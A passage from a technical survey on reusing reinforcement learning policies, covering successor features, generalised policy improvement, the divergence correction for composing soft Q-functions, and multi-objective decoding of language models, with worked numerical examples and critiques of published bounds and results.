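The proof bounds how much an agent loses by following a policy that is optimal for a slightly different reward. If two rewards never differ by more than $\delta$ in any step, the value of a fixed policy differs by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ between them, and so does the optimal value. A policy that is optimal for one reward therefore loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the other. For linear rewards, $\delta$ is at most $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the weights. The GPI theorem completes the proof, because it guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the stored policy with the nearest weights, apart from the usual penalty for errors in the values.

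The longest feature vector in the hall, at the lower exit, has a length of about 1.06. The nearest trained weights to $(1,0.2)$ are $(1,0)$, at a distance of 0.2. With exact values and a discount of 0.9, the theorem bounds the loss at $20 \times 1.06 \times 0.2 \approx 4.2$, but the largest possible return from the hall is 1, and the agent loses nothing. With weights $(1,1)$, the bound is about 21, the largest possible return is 1.35, and the agent loses 0.35. For new weights $(1,x)$, the bound is below the largest possible return, and therefore informative, only if $x$ is below about 0.047.

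This is partly because an episode in the hall ends with its first reward, while the theorem allows for a loss at every step forever. The comparison is fairer in a task where rewards keep coming. No reward can be larger than $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert$ in either direction, so all returns lie between plus and minus $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert/(1-\gamma)$. As a fraction of that range, the bound is

$$\frac{\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

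The discount cancels. For the weights $(1,0.2)$, the fraction is about 0.2, so the guarantee is meaningful. If $w$ is closer to zero than to the nearest trained weights, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how similar two tasks are. A policy that is optimal for $(1,0)$ is also optimal for $(3,0)$, but the theorem as stated allows a loss of 42. Rescaling the trained weights before measuring the distance can fix this case. Choosing features so that nearby weights always lead to similar behavior is harder, and Barreto and colleagues leave that question open. They do suggest storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those already in the library.

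### Rewards that the features miss

Linearity is a restriction only when one set of features has to serve many tasks, since for a single task the reward itself can be the feature. Suppose the lower exit leads into the rain, getting wet reduces the reward by 0.8, and neither feature records whether the agent gets wet. With both weights at 1, an agent on the landing still values the lower exit at 1.5. It leaves that way and earns 0.7, although it could have earned 0.9 by climbing back and taking a side exit. Its successor features are already perfectly accurate, so training them longer wouldn't help.

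Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the guarantee to such tasks. They choose a reference reward $r_i$ that the features can express and that lies close to the true reward $r$. The agent computes its values for $r_i$, and its loss on the true task is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r-r_i\rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_\infty + \varepsilon\right).$$

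The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference over all states and actions. The bound adds the part of the reward that the features don't capture, the distance from the reference task to the nearest task in the library, and the error in the values. For the rain, the first term alone allows a loss of 16, while the actual loss from the landing is 0.2. The result is useful mainly because it shows the method degrades gradually as the features get worse.

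The same paper proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. If the true features are linear mixtures of those rewards, the rewards can express every task that the features could. Each entry of the successor features is then an ordinary action value, for one stored policy on one earlier task. The hall example works this way. The researchers also report a test in a 3D environment with first-person images, where the method produced very good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately.

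Di Ventura and colleagues combine the sources of error in one bound. With $w_r$ as the weights that approximate the reward $r$, and $\tilde\psi_i$ as the learned estimate of policy $i$'s successor features, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_i\lVert w_r-w_i\rVert + \lVert r-\phi^\top w_r\rVert_\infty + \lVert w_r\rVert\,\max_i\lVert\psi^{\pi_i}-\tilde\psi_i\rVert_\infty\right).$$

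The bound's three terms correspond to missing policies, missing features and inaccurate forecasts. In their appendix, Di Ventura and colleagues omit the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ from the last term, but the bound fails without it. If L is the agent's only task in the hall and the agent has L's optimal policy, the first two terms are zero, but forecast errors of 0.051 are still enough to make it wait forever and lose 1. The appendix's version would limit this loss to 0.051, and restoring the factor raises the limit to 1.02.

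Di Ventura and colleagues also measured the errors in a small four-room grid with 104 positions, using features that showed which block of the grid the agent was in. Smaller blocks gave more features, which could express more rewards, until the reward error vanished. But the error from missing policies grew, because the same number of policies had to cover a larger space of possible weights. Adding features therefore calls for adding policies to the library.

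One alternative is to train a single network that takes the weights as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. In principle, these universal successor features remove the error from missing policies. In the grid, however, they had a much larger approximation error because one network had to generalize across all the policies.

### Which policies to store

For the hall, adding the right policy to the library solves the problem. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) work out which policies are enough in general. They borrow the convex coverage set from research on agents with several objectives. This set of policies includes an optimal one for every choice of weights. They prove that GPI over such a set is optimal on every linear task with non-negative weights that add up to one.

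The proof is simple, because the library already contains an optimal policy for the new task and GPI performs at least as well as every policy in the library. With a complete set, the agent could pick the best stored policy at the start and follow it throughout. GPI's ability to switch between policies matters while the set is incomplete.

Scaling the weights so that they add up to one doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. However, requiring non-negative weights excludes some tasks. An agent that should sometimes seek and sometimes avoid an object needs either negative weights or a second feature that counts the object negatively.

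Alegre and colleagues build the set using optimistic linear support. The agent first learns a policy for each feature alone. It then finds the corner weights, which are the weights at which the best stored policy changes. It trains a new policy at the corner with the most room for improvement and repeats this until no corner can be improved.

For an agent that starts in the hall, the method works as follows:

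1. The agent trains with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and learns to take the left and the right exit. Their feature totals from the hall are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.
2. The two policies are equally good at $(0.5,0.5)$, where each is worth 0.5. Training there produces the policy that takes the stairs, with totals of $(0.675,0.675)$ and a value of 0.675.
3. The new corners are at $(0.675,0.325)$ and $(0.325,0.675)$, where the stairs tie with a side exit. Training at these weights produces nothing better, so the method stops.

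The library needs three policies, and finding them takes five rounds of training.

Each policy's value is a straight line in the weights, so the optimal value, which is the maximum of many such lines, can only bend upward. Between two neighboring corners, the value of the best stored policy is a single straight line, so the gap between it and the optimal value is largest at one of those corners. Checking only the corners is therefore enough, because if none of them has a gap, there is no gap anywhere.

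The method is called "optimistic" because of how it chooses its next corner. It computes the highest value consistent with the optimal values it has already found. At $(0.5,0.5)$ in the hall, the first two rounds of training show that neither goal's total can exceed 1, so the optimistic estimate is 1 and the possible improvement is 0.5. This estimate affects only the order of training, so the final set is complete regardless of that order.

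Alegre and colleagues first tested the method in a game where a submarine collects treasure under a time penalty. GPI recovered every policy in the coverage set from three stored policies, so the number of stored policies can sometimes be much smaller than the number GPI can produce from them.

The experiments also included a four-room task and a simulated robot arm. In the four-room task, a competing method that always trains on the worst-case reward had the better library for the first five rounds but then stopped improving, while optimistic linear support kept improving. With the robot arm, optimistic linear support solved the problem after five rounds. The other methods came close after 15 rounds but did not match it.

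### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues ran the original tests of successor features with GPI. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms towards a goal that always gave a reward of 1. On the way, it could pick up 12 objects of three types. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each type, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. Each run covered 250 tasks, or five million steps.

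Probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier way of transferring old policies, earned about twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning. Successor features with GPI earned more than twice as much as policy reuse. These results are averages over 30 runs.

The setup helped the agent, which knew when each task began, could store an unlimited number of policies, and in one version received features that predicted the rewards perfectly. Another version learned its features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. After those tasks, it reached good performance faster than the version with perfect features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more places and so gave the agent more to learn from at each step.

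The researchers also tested whether the library itself was responsible for the gains by turning off GPI, so that the agent carried only its latest successor features from one task to the next. This agent still did better than policy reuse at first, but the two eventually performed equally well. The agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. This is fairly direct evidence that taking the maximum over old policies improved performance beyond what the agent gained from the way it represented values.

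The researchers also made the features worse by adding random noise and 15 worthless objects of six new types. Each change reduced the return gradually and roughly independently of the other. The later bounds suggest such a gradual decline, though they are too loose to predict its size.

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. The researchers combined successor features with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method for training Q-functions with neural networks. The agent quickly became near-optimal on each target it trained on, while also improving on all the others, including the eight it never trained on.

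The agent practiced reaching only four of the 12 targets, but its 12 features measured how close the arm was to each one. During practice, it therefore also learned to predict how close the arm would be to the other eight, which were used for testing. The experiment shows that old policies can serve new goals if the features already measure what those goals depend on. It doesn't test goals that depend on something the features don't measure.

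The distance theorem can't explain this success either. Each task put a weight of 1 on its own target and 0 on the rest, so the weight vectors for any two targets were $\sqrt{2}$ apart, whether the targets were neighbors or on opposite sides of the arm. This distance is greater than the length of each weight vector, which is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The old policies probably transferred well because of where the targets were in space, which these weights don't encode.

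### Learning features and coping with new surroundings

In most of these methods, the agent learns its features first and then its successor features. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that features learned this way may be hard to forecast, so errors from the two stages can compound. TD-JEPA, a 2026 method by Marco Bagatella and colleagues, trains the features and successor features with a single objective. The features appear in both the prediction and the target, so the network can adjust them while it learns to forecast them.

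Another 2026 method, by Chongyi Zheng and colleagues, simplifies learning by predicting only the consequences of the policy that collected the training data. For any new reward, the agent then takes one step of greedy improvement on that policy. Di Ventura and colleagues say the method's results are good but that it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy. In the hall example, the policy can still miss the stairs after one improvement step.

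All of this assumes that only the reward changes. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, allow the surroundings to change too. They assume that the probability of each next state is also a weighted sum of features, with weights $p$ for the new environment and $q$ for a reference environment. Their agent learns a table of forecasts $\tau$ and computes

$$Q(s,a) = p^\top\,\tau(s,a)\,w,$$

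where $\tau$ also depends on the stored policy and on $q$. The agent can thus change the reward weights and the environment weights without further training. But the formula applies the new environment to the next step only, and assumes that everything afterwards happens as in the reference environment.

That can lead to very bad choices. Suppose the library now includes the policy that takes the stairs, both goals have a weight of 1, and the lower exit has jammed shut. On the landing, the agent correctly predicts that its next attempt to open the door will fail but expects the one after that to succeed, so it values trying the door at $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. Climbing back up scores at most $0.9 \times 1.35 = 1.215$. The agent stays on the landing and earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.9 by climbing back up and taking a side exit.

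Nikulski and colleagues account for such errors in an extended version of the distance theorem. The extra terms grow with the mismatch between the environments and are zero when there is none. In tests on a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, they report a policy accuracy of 93.6% for their network, against 86.7% for universal successor features. Their network reached 86.8% when trained with changes in the reward alone and 91.3% when trained with changes in the dynamics alone, so learning about changes in the dynamics seems to have contributed most of the improvement on this benchmark.

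### Do people reuse policies in this way?

Psychologists have used successor features and GPI as a model of human choice. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave people tasks that each involved two successive choices. The outcomes had several features, and the reward for each feature changed between tasks. They compared people's choices with four kinds of model. One reused old policies through successor features and GPI, and another learned a single value function across tasks and extrapolated it to new ones. The other two were standard model-based planning, which works out the best route from a model of the environment, and model-free learning, which learns values directly from experience.

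In the hall, for example, someone practices only with the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and then encounters $(1,1)$. A planner who knows the building goes down the stairs and earns 1.35, while someone who reuses old policies takes a side exit and earns 1. This mistake helps distinguish the two models, which would make the same choice on many easier tasks.

Tomov and colleagues ran three exploratory experiments and then a large preregistered one, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Among participants who learned the task, the evidence favored reuse of earlier policies, but this result may not apply to people who failed to learn it. Choices alone also don't establish the mechanism, because a person who simply remembered a few good destinations and compared them at the new prices might choose in much the same way.

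Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. They scanned 38 people's brains using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. The participants learned the best solutions to a set of training tasks and then faced new tasks. They tended to reuse the old solutions, and which one they reused depended on the new rewards. Neither repeating past choices nor planning with a complete model of the environment could explain this.

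On the new tasks, the researchers detected activity patterns associated with the old solutions that the GPI model would select, both in visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex. People with stronger patterns in visual areas also reused old solutions more. These findings make it more plausible that people recall past solutions when they choose, but they are correlational and don't establish that the brain stores totals for each feature and multiplies them by weights. In both studies, the experimenters told participants what each feature was currently worth, so the results don't show how people form their own priorities.

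## When two values conflict: compromise, interference and a correction

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, which two components score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). The sums are 10, 10 and 12, so the agent takes the third action, although neither component ranks it first. If the episode ends there, that choice is correct, because each score is just a reward. *Lever* (2026), a method for reusing stored policies, relies on this in one of its settings, where it adds Q-values at a discount of zero, so they contain only immediate rewards.

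The third action is worth taking because it is better than a coin toss between the other two, which would give each goal 5 on average. If it scored (4, 4), either of the others would have a higher sum and would be the better choice.

Now suppose the same numbers are separately optimized values in a longer task, and the third action leads down a corridor to a fork. One branch is worth 6 to the first goal and nothing to the second, and the other is the reverse. Each component's forecast of 6 is correct for an agent that pursues only that goal. But the agent can take only one branch, so the action is worth 6 in total, and the agent gives up 10 by choosing it. The scores would also be (6, 6) if the corridor led to a single room worth 6 to each goal, so the agent can't tell from the scores alone which corridor it is in.

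### Compromise and interference

The third action is a real compromise in the corridor with the single room, but in the corridor with the fork, choosing it is a mild case of interference, where mixing two components leaves the agent worse off than following one of them. In a severe case, the mixture serves neither goal, as when the agent in the hall waits forever.

Interference is a familiar problem in robotics, where a common method is to add up the movements proposed by separate components. If one component pulls the robot towards a target and another pushes it away from an obstacle in between, the two can cancel. *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026) describes this problem, as do Urain and colleagues, who note that it makes the robot oscillate or get stuck. They compared their own method, a product of policies, with two methods that add proposals. All three reached the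 target nearly every time when there were few obstacles. In the harder of two cage-like layouts, the product succeeded in 46 of 100 trials, while the additive methods succeeded in 5 and 4. Urain and colleagues think that conflicts between the proposals explain the gap, though a success rate of 46% also suggests that the robot needed a longer-range planner.

A component can interfere with parts of an action that don't affect its own reward. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, Liu and Ahmad (2023) trained one policy to control a simulated robot's horizontal position and another to control its vertical position. The first policy still outputs some vertical force, which is arbitrary because its reward doesn't depend on it. Multiplying the policies mixes this noise into the vertical movement that the second policy controls.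 Liu and Ahmad reduced the noise by estimating how strongly each part of an action affects each feature and weighting the policies accordingly. This did better than both GPI and plain multiplication in one of their transfer tests, but they offer no guarantee of performance.

Combining the parameters of two policy networks can be worse still. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a test with a simulated running robot, in which one network was trained to weight two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and the other 0.4 to 0.6. Although the networks started from identical parameters and their preferences were similar, every network interpolated between them earned poor returns under both sets of preferences.

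### Three pairs of tasks on a grid

Hunt and colleagues built three pairs of tasks that show when averaging works, when GPI works and when both fail. The agent moves diagonally on an 8-by-8 grid, without a time limit, and the total reward is the average of two component rewards. The researchers computed the component values exactly, so any failure comes from the combination rule.

One component rewards the agent for being on the left and the other for being on the right. The agent can't do both at once, so the best plan is to pick a side and stay there. GPI does well because each stored policy already does this. Averaging does poorly because the agent doesn't commit to either side.

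A corridor of eight squares shows why. L receives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends at the left end, and R receives the same at the right end. The agent stands three steps from the left end and four from the right, with a discount of 0.9. L's ordinary action values favor moving left by 1.39, and R's favor moving right by 1.25, so their average favors left by only 0.07. The true margin, for an agent that will settle at one end, is 0.36, which GPI computes exactly. Under the exponential formula at a temperature of 0.1, the agent moves left 67% of the time if it uses the average and 97% of the time if it uses the true values. The averaged agent keeps changing direction because the two components' preferences nearly cancel.

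The goals "left" and "up" are compatible, and averaging does well. The "left" component gives about equally high values to both leftward diagonals, the "up" component does the same for both upward ones, and the up-left move scores highly with both. GPI does not consistently exploit this overlap. It values each action as if the agent would then follow one stored policy, and the "left" policy is not rewarded for going up. An early step upward therefore seems to bring little lasting benefit, especially far from the rewards.

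In the **"tricky" pair**, each component gives a reward of 1 at its own place in the bottom left corner, and the two places don't overlap. Both components also give 0.75 in the top right corner. This is much like the hall with two exits, except that the agent can keep collecting the reward. The best total reward per step is 0.5 in the bottom left and 0.75 in the top right, so the agent should go to the top right, but it doesn't with averaging or GPI.

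In a simplified version, the agent stands four moves from either corner and the discount is 0.9. The ordinary values of its first move are as follows.

| First move | Average of component values | GPI | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the separate rewards | 6.56 | 3.28 | 3.99 |
| Towards the shared reward | 5.31 | 2.66 | 4.92 |

Averaging overvalues the separate rewards because each component's values are computed as if the agent collected that component's reward of 1 at every step. GPI correctly counts only one of these rewards, but it undervalues the shared reward because both stored policies would turn back after one move towards it. Each policy pursues a single goal, for which a reward of 1 is worth the longer trip. Averaging and GPI therefore both choose the wrong corner, where the agent can get at most 3.28 instead of 4.92.

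A classification in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) fits these tasks well. When objectives are aligned, as left and up nearly are, one policy is best for any weights. Under linear conflict, such as left against right, switching between the two single-goal policies gives every worthwhile trade-off. Under concave conflict, as in the tricky pair, some of the best trade-offs require an intermediate policy that would not be learned from either goal alone.

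Hunt and colleagues call averaging optimistic because it acts on values that are too high, and GPI pessimistic because it acts on values that are too low. Liu and Ahmad draw the same contrast, but they also say that averaging the stored policies' values on the total reward gives an overestimate. This can't be right, because that average never exceeds the largest of those values, which is the GPI score and is itself too low.

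*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* finds a similar tension in teams of agents. It concludes that no fixed rule can always do at least as well as the library of stored policies and also serve objectives that none of those policies serves.

### GPI with soft values

The grid tests used a version of GPI for soft policies. Let $Q^i$ be the soft Q-function of stored policy $\pi_i$ on the new task, including the entropy of that policy's later choices. The agent scores each action by the largest of these values, $Q_{\max}(s,a)$, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q_{\max}(s,a)/\alpha}$. Hunt and colleagues proved that the soft Q-function of the resulting policy $\pi$, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for every state and action.

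The proof adds one step to the proof for ordinary GPI. For any scores, the exponential formula maximizes the sum of expected score and entropy bonus. A stored policy falls short of this maximum by $\alpha$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's policy, a measure of disagreement that is never negative. Switching to the agent's policy therefore cannot lower the value. But the guarantee covers reward and entropy together, so the agent may earn less reward than a stored policy if it acts more randomly.

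To make successor features work with soft values, Hunt and colleagues add the entropy bonus to every entry of $\psi$. Multiplying $\psi$ by the priority weights then counts the bonus exactly once, if the weights sum to one.

### The divergence correction

Their main result removes the error from averaging altogether. Let $b$ be the weight on the first component reward and $1-b$ the weight on the second. The optimal soft Q-function for the total reward is then

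$$Q_b^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1^*(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2^*(s,a) - C_b(s,a),$$

where $C_b$ solves

$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\exp\left(-\frac{C_b(s',a')}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

Hunt and colleagues call this the divergence correction. It is an equality, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues had only bounded the error. The proof tracks soft backups from the average, as theirs did, but keeps the exact loss for each action. Suppose that after some number of backups the estimate equals the average minus a function $C$. Its soft value in the next state is

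$$b\,V_1^*(s') + (1-b)\,V_2^*(s') + \alpha\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^b\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha}.$$

Adding the current reward to the discounted soft value again gives the average minus an updated $C$. The backups converge to the optimal soft Q-function, so $C$ converges to the exact correction.

The earlier bound used the largest loss over all actions, but the exact formula gives less weight to actions with a large correction. A future conflict therefore lowers the value only slightly if the agent can easily avoid it.

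The equation is easy to solve when the disagreement is the same everywhere. Suppose that in every state one component's policy splits 0.8 to 0.2 between two actions and the other's splits 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights and a temperature of 1, the sum of the policy terms is $2\sqrt{0.8\times0.2} = 0.8$. Since $C$ is then a constant,

$$C = -\gamma\log\left(0.8\,e^{-C}\right) = \gamma\,(0.223 + C), \qquad C = \frac{0.9\times0.223}{1-0.9} \approx 2.0$$

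at a discount of 0.9. This is the gap of 2.01 found earlier in the room with two buttons.

A constant correction like this one changes no decisions, but the correction matters when some actions lead to more conflict than others. In the simplified tricky task, the average is too high by about 2.6 for the move towards the separate rewards and by about 0.4 for the move towards the shared one. Subtracting these errors reverses the choice. On the full grid, where the components' policies agree in many states but differ strongly in the bottom left corner, the correction produced optimal behavior for the tricky pair and both other pairs.

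### From the grid to simulated bodies

Hunt and colleagues then ran a version of the tricky task with four simulated bodies, using neural networks instead of exact tables. They compared averaging, GPI and the correction with a fourth method, which trains one Q-function with the mixture weight $b$ as an extra input.

| Body | Methods that mostly found the shared reward | Methods that mostly did not |
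|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | Correction, Q-function with $b$ as input | Averaging, GPI |
| Arm with five joints | Correction, Q-function with $b$ as input | Averaging, GPI |
| Jumping ball | Correction, GPI, Q-function with $b$ as input | Averaging |
| Four-legged "ant" | Correction, GPI | Averaging, Q-function with $b$ as input |

The correction is the only method that succeeded with all four bodies, though each result comes from three or five training runs. For the moving point, a plot of the scores at the starting position shows that both components and their average favored moving down and left. The learned correction was large in those directions, and subtracting it gave the upward route the highest score.

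GPI's success with the ball and the ant is more surprising because it failed on the grid. Hunt and colleagues report that GPI's performance depended noticeably on the temperature. The discount may also have contributed, since it was 0.9 for the ball and 0.95 for the ant but 0.99 for the point and the arm. With a lower discount, a stored policy is more likely to choose a nearby reward of 0.75 over a distant reward of 1, and so less likely to turn back from the shared reward. The experiments didn't isolate the discount's effect.

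The ant also faced a task with two separate rewards and no shared one. With averaging, it tended to end up between the two targets, a clear case of interference. GPI and the correction both did well.

For the arm and the ball, however, the researchers had to help the agent explore. They trained an additional policy to reach the shared target and used it to collect data, but not to act in the final test. With the correction, the agent can learn that a compromise is worth more than it seems, but it still needs data from the states where the compromise happens.

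### What the correction costs

Averaging needs no training beyond that of the components, but the correction requires another network to learn $C_b$ for every state, action and mixture weight. In a continuous action space, the agent must also sample actions and weight them by their corrected scores. Hunt and colleagues used 1,000 samples per decision in their tests.

Much of this cost comes from having to handle every possible $b$. Hunt and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper version that learns the correction only for equal weights and estimates the rest by

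$$C_b(s,a) \approx 4b(1-b)\,C_{1/2}(s,a).$$

The formula is exact if both policies are bell curves of the same width and the correction doesn't depend on the action. It is also accurate for the 0.8 and 0.2 policies, giving 1.51 at $b = 0.25$ when the true correction is 1.48. For policies that split 0.99 to 0.01 in opposite directions, it gives 10.9 when the true correction is 9.6, so it subtracts too much when the component policies differ sharply.

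In the experiments, this version did almost as well as the full correction except with the moving point. There it needed a safeguard that used the higher of the corrected score and the GPI score. GPI scores are lower bounds on the optimal values, so a corrected score below them must be too low.

The correction has the practical advantage of needing only the finished components and a record of experience, whereas GPI with successor features and the Q-function with $b$ as an input both need a record of every component's reward during training. But learning the correction amounts to solving a new reinforcement learning problem. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) show in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the negative of the correction is the optimal soft value function of another task, in which the agent receives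 a penalty for entering states where the components disagree and for departing from the averaged policy.

The theorem also covers any bounded function of the component rewards, including the minimum and the maximum. In a small maze where the total reward was the maximum of two components' rewards, the correction converged in far fewer rounds of computation than the new value function did from scratch. Both used a known model of the maze, so the comparison doesn't show how much experience an agent would save.

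The correction also makes it harder to explain an agent's behavior by a few separate values, because $C_b$ is specific to a pair of components and an environment. To mix two soft values optimally, an agent must have learned something about how they conflict as well as the values themselves, or have planned or trained on the mixture directly.

The number of pairwise corrections grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each correction covers only mixtures of its two components. Hunt and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for any number of components, with a single correction that depends on all the weights. They expect this correction to be harder to learn as components are added, and suggest that GPI may be more practical for combining many policies.

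## Language models tuned for different rewards and combined at each token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Developers often tune a model for a reward such as helpfulness or safety. They can combine copies tuned for different rewards by multiplying the copies' next-token probabilities. This amounts to averaging soft Q-functions, which ignores conflicts that arise later in the answer.

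### Tuned models as soft Q-functions

Tuning usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before tuning. The penalty discourages odd answers that happen to score well. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right),$$

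where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what this means for single tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one charge per token. The objective is then an ordinary soft one, with temperature $\beta$ and no discounting. Each token earns $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the last token also earns $R$. As for any optimal soft policy,

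$$\beta\log\pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Since $V^*(s)$ doesn't depend on the token, averaging the log-probabilities of several tuned models has the same effect on the next token as averaging their soft Q-functions.

Rafailov and colleagues also point out that any language model's outputs are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The equation therefore fits even a model that nobody tuned for a reward, so it is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

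### Whole answers and single tokens

Suppose developers tune several models from the same reference, with the same $\beta$, for rewards $R_i$. If the weights $w_i$ add up to one, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i^*(y|x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\right),$$

which is the optimal policy for the total reward. The result is exact however much the models disagree, because a complete answer leaves no later choices to disagree about.

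There are far too many possible answers to compute this product directly, so engineers multiply the next-token probabilities instead and rescale them to add up to one at every step. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the combination for several rewards and calls this step an "autoregressive approximation". The exact next-token probability has an extra factor:

$$\pi_w(a|s) \propto \left[\prod_i \pi_i^*(a|s)^{w_i}\right] O(s,a), \qquad O(s,a) = \sum_z \prod_i \pi_i^*(z|s,a)^{w_i}.$$

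The sum runs over every way $z$ of finishing the answer. It measures the models' overlap, as before, but over the whole rest of the answer. Multiplying token by token leaves it out. (The quantity $-\beta\log O$ is the divergence correction of Hunt and colleagues with a discount of one.)

This example combines two models with equal weights, and each answer has two tokens. Both models give the first token "a" a probability of 0.6 and "b" 0.4. After "a", the first model gives "c" a probability of 0.99 and "d" 0.01, and the second model does the reverse. After "b", both models give "c" and "d" a probability of 0.5 each. The last column shows the average of the two rewards, assuming a reference model that gives all four answers equal probability, $\beta = 1$, and a reward of 0 for the answers that start with "b".

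| Answer | First model | Second model | Token by token | Whole-answer product | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.115 | −1.21 |
| a d | 0.006 | 0.594 | 0.30 | 0.115 | −1.21 |
| b c | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.385 | 0 |
| b d | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.385 | 0 |

Token by token, the combination starts with "a" 60% of the time, since both models do. But the overlap after "a" is only $2\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.199$, while after "b" it is 1. The exact probability of "a" is therefore

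$$\frac{0.6\times0.199}{0.6\times0.199+0.4\times1}\approx0.23.$$

This is the same problem as the corridor with the fork, but with tokens. Each ending after "a" is worth 1.09 for one reward and −3.51 for the other. A combination that always takes the most probable token does even worse, because it starts with "a" every time.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024). At each step, MOD picks the token with the highest weighted product of the models' probabilities.

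In their main test, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conversations to make a reference model. They then used reinforcement learning to tune three copies of it, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Existing reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, supplied the rewards and graded the results on 2,000 prompts. The researchers mainly compared their method with rewarded soups, which averages the copies' parameters instead of their predictions.

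With equal weights, MOD had an average reward of 0.44 and rewarded soups had 0.39. The paper's abstract reports this as a 12.8% improvement, but the percentage means little because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would reduce the improvement to 3.6%. MOD scored lower than rewarded soups on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49) and higher on harmlessness and humor.

MOD did better in seven of the ten mixtures that Shi and colleagues tried. It compares less favorably with the three original models, whose scores they also list. For each mixture, the last column of the table applies the mixture's weights to each original model's scores and gives the highest of the three totals.

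| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humor) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humor) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humor) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

A single model earns a higher total reward than either method in all ten mixtures, so a user who cared only about that total would have done better to use one model alone.

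Even the exact product would be expected to show some of this shortfall. With equal weights, each reward counts only a third as much against the penalty as it did when its own model was tuned, so the combination tends to stay closer to the reference model. That closeness improves the penalized objective but is not counted in the table's scores. Shi and colleagues could not measure the distance from the reference, because MOD picks tokens without defining a policy to sample from, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from diluting the rewards and how much from ignoring later disagreement.

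Shi and colleagues also trained models directly on weighted pairs of rewards, and MOD had mixed results against these jointly trained models. It generally did better on summaries of Reddit posts, scored for quality and faithfulness, but worse on harmlessness and humor. In a third test, on safety, it did slightly worse than a different joint method. Where MOD did better, the reason was probably imperfect training, as in the cylinder experiment, or a difference in how far the models moved from the reference.

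### What the guarantee covers

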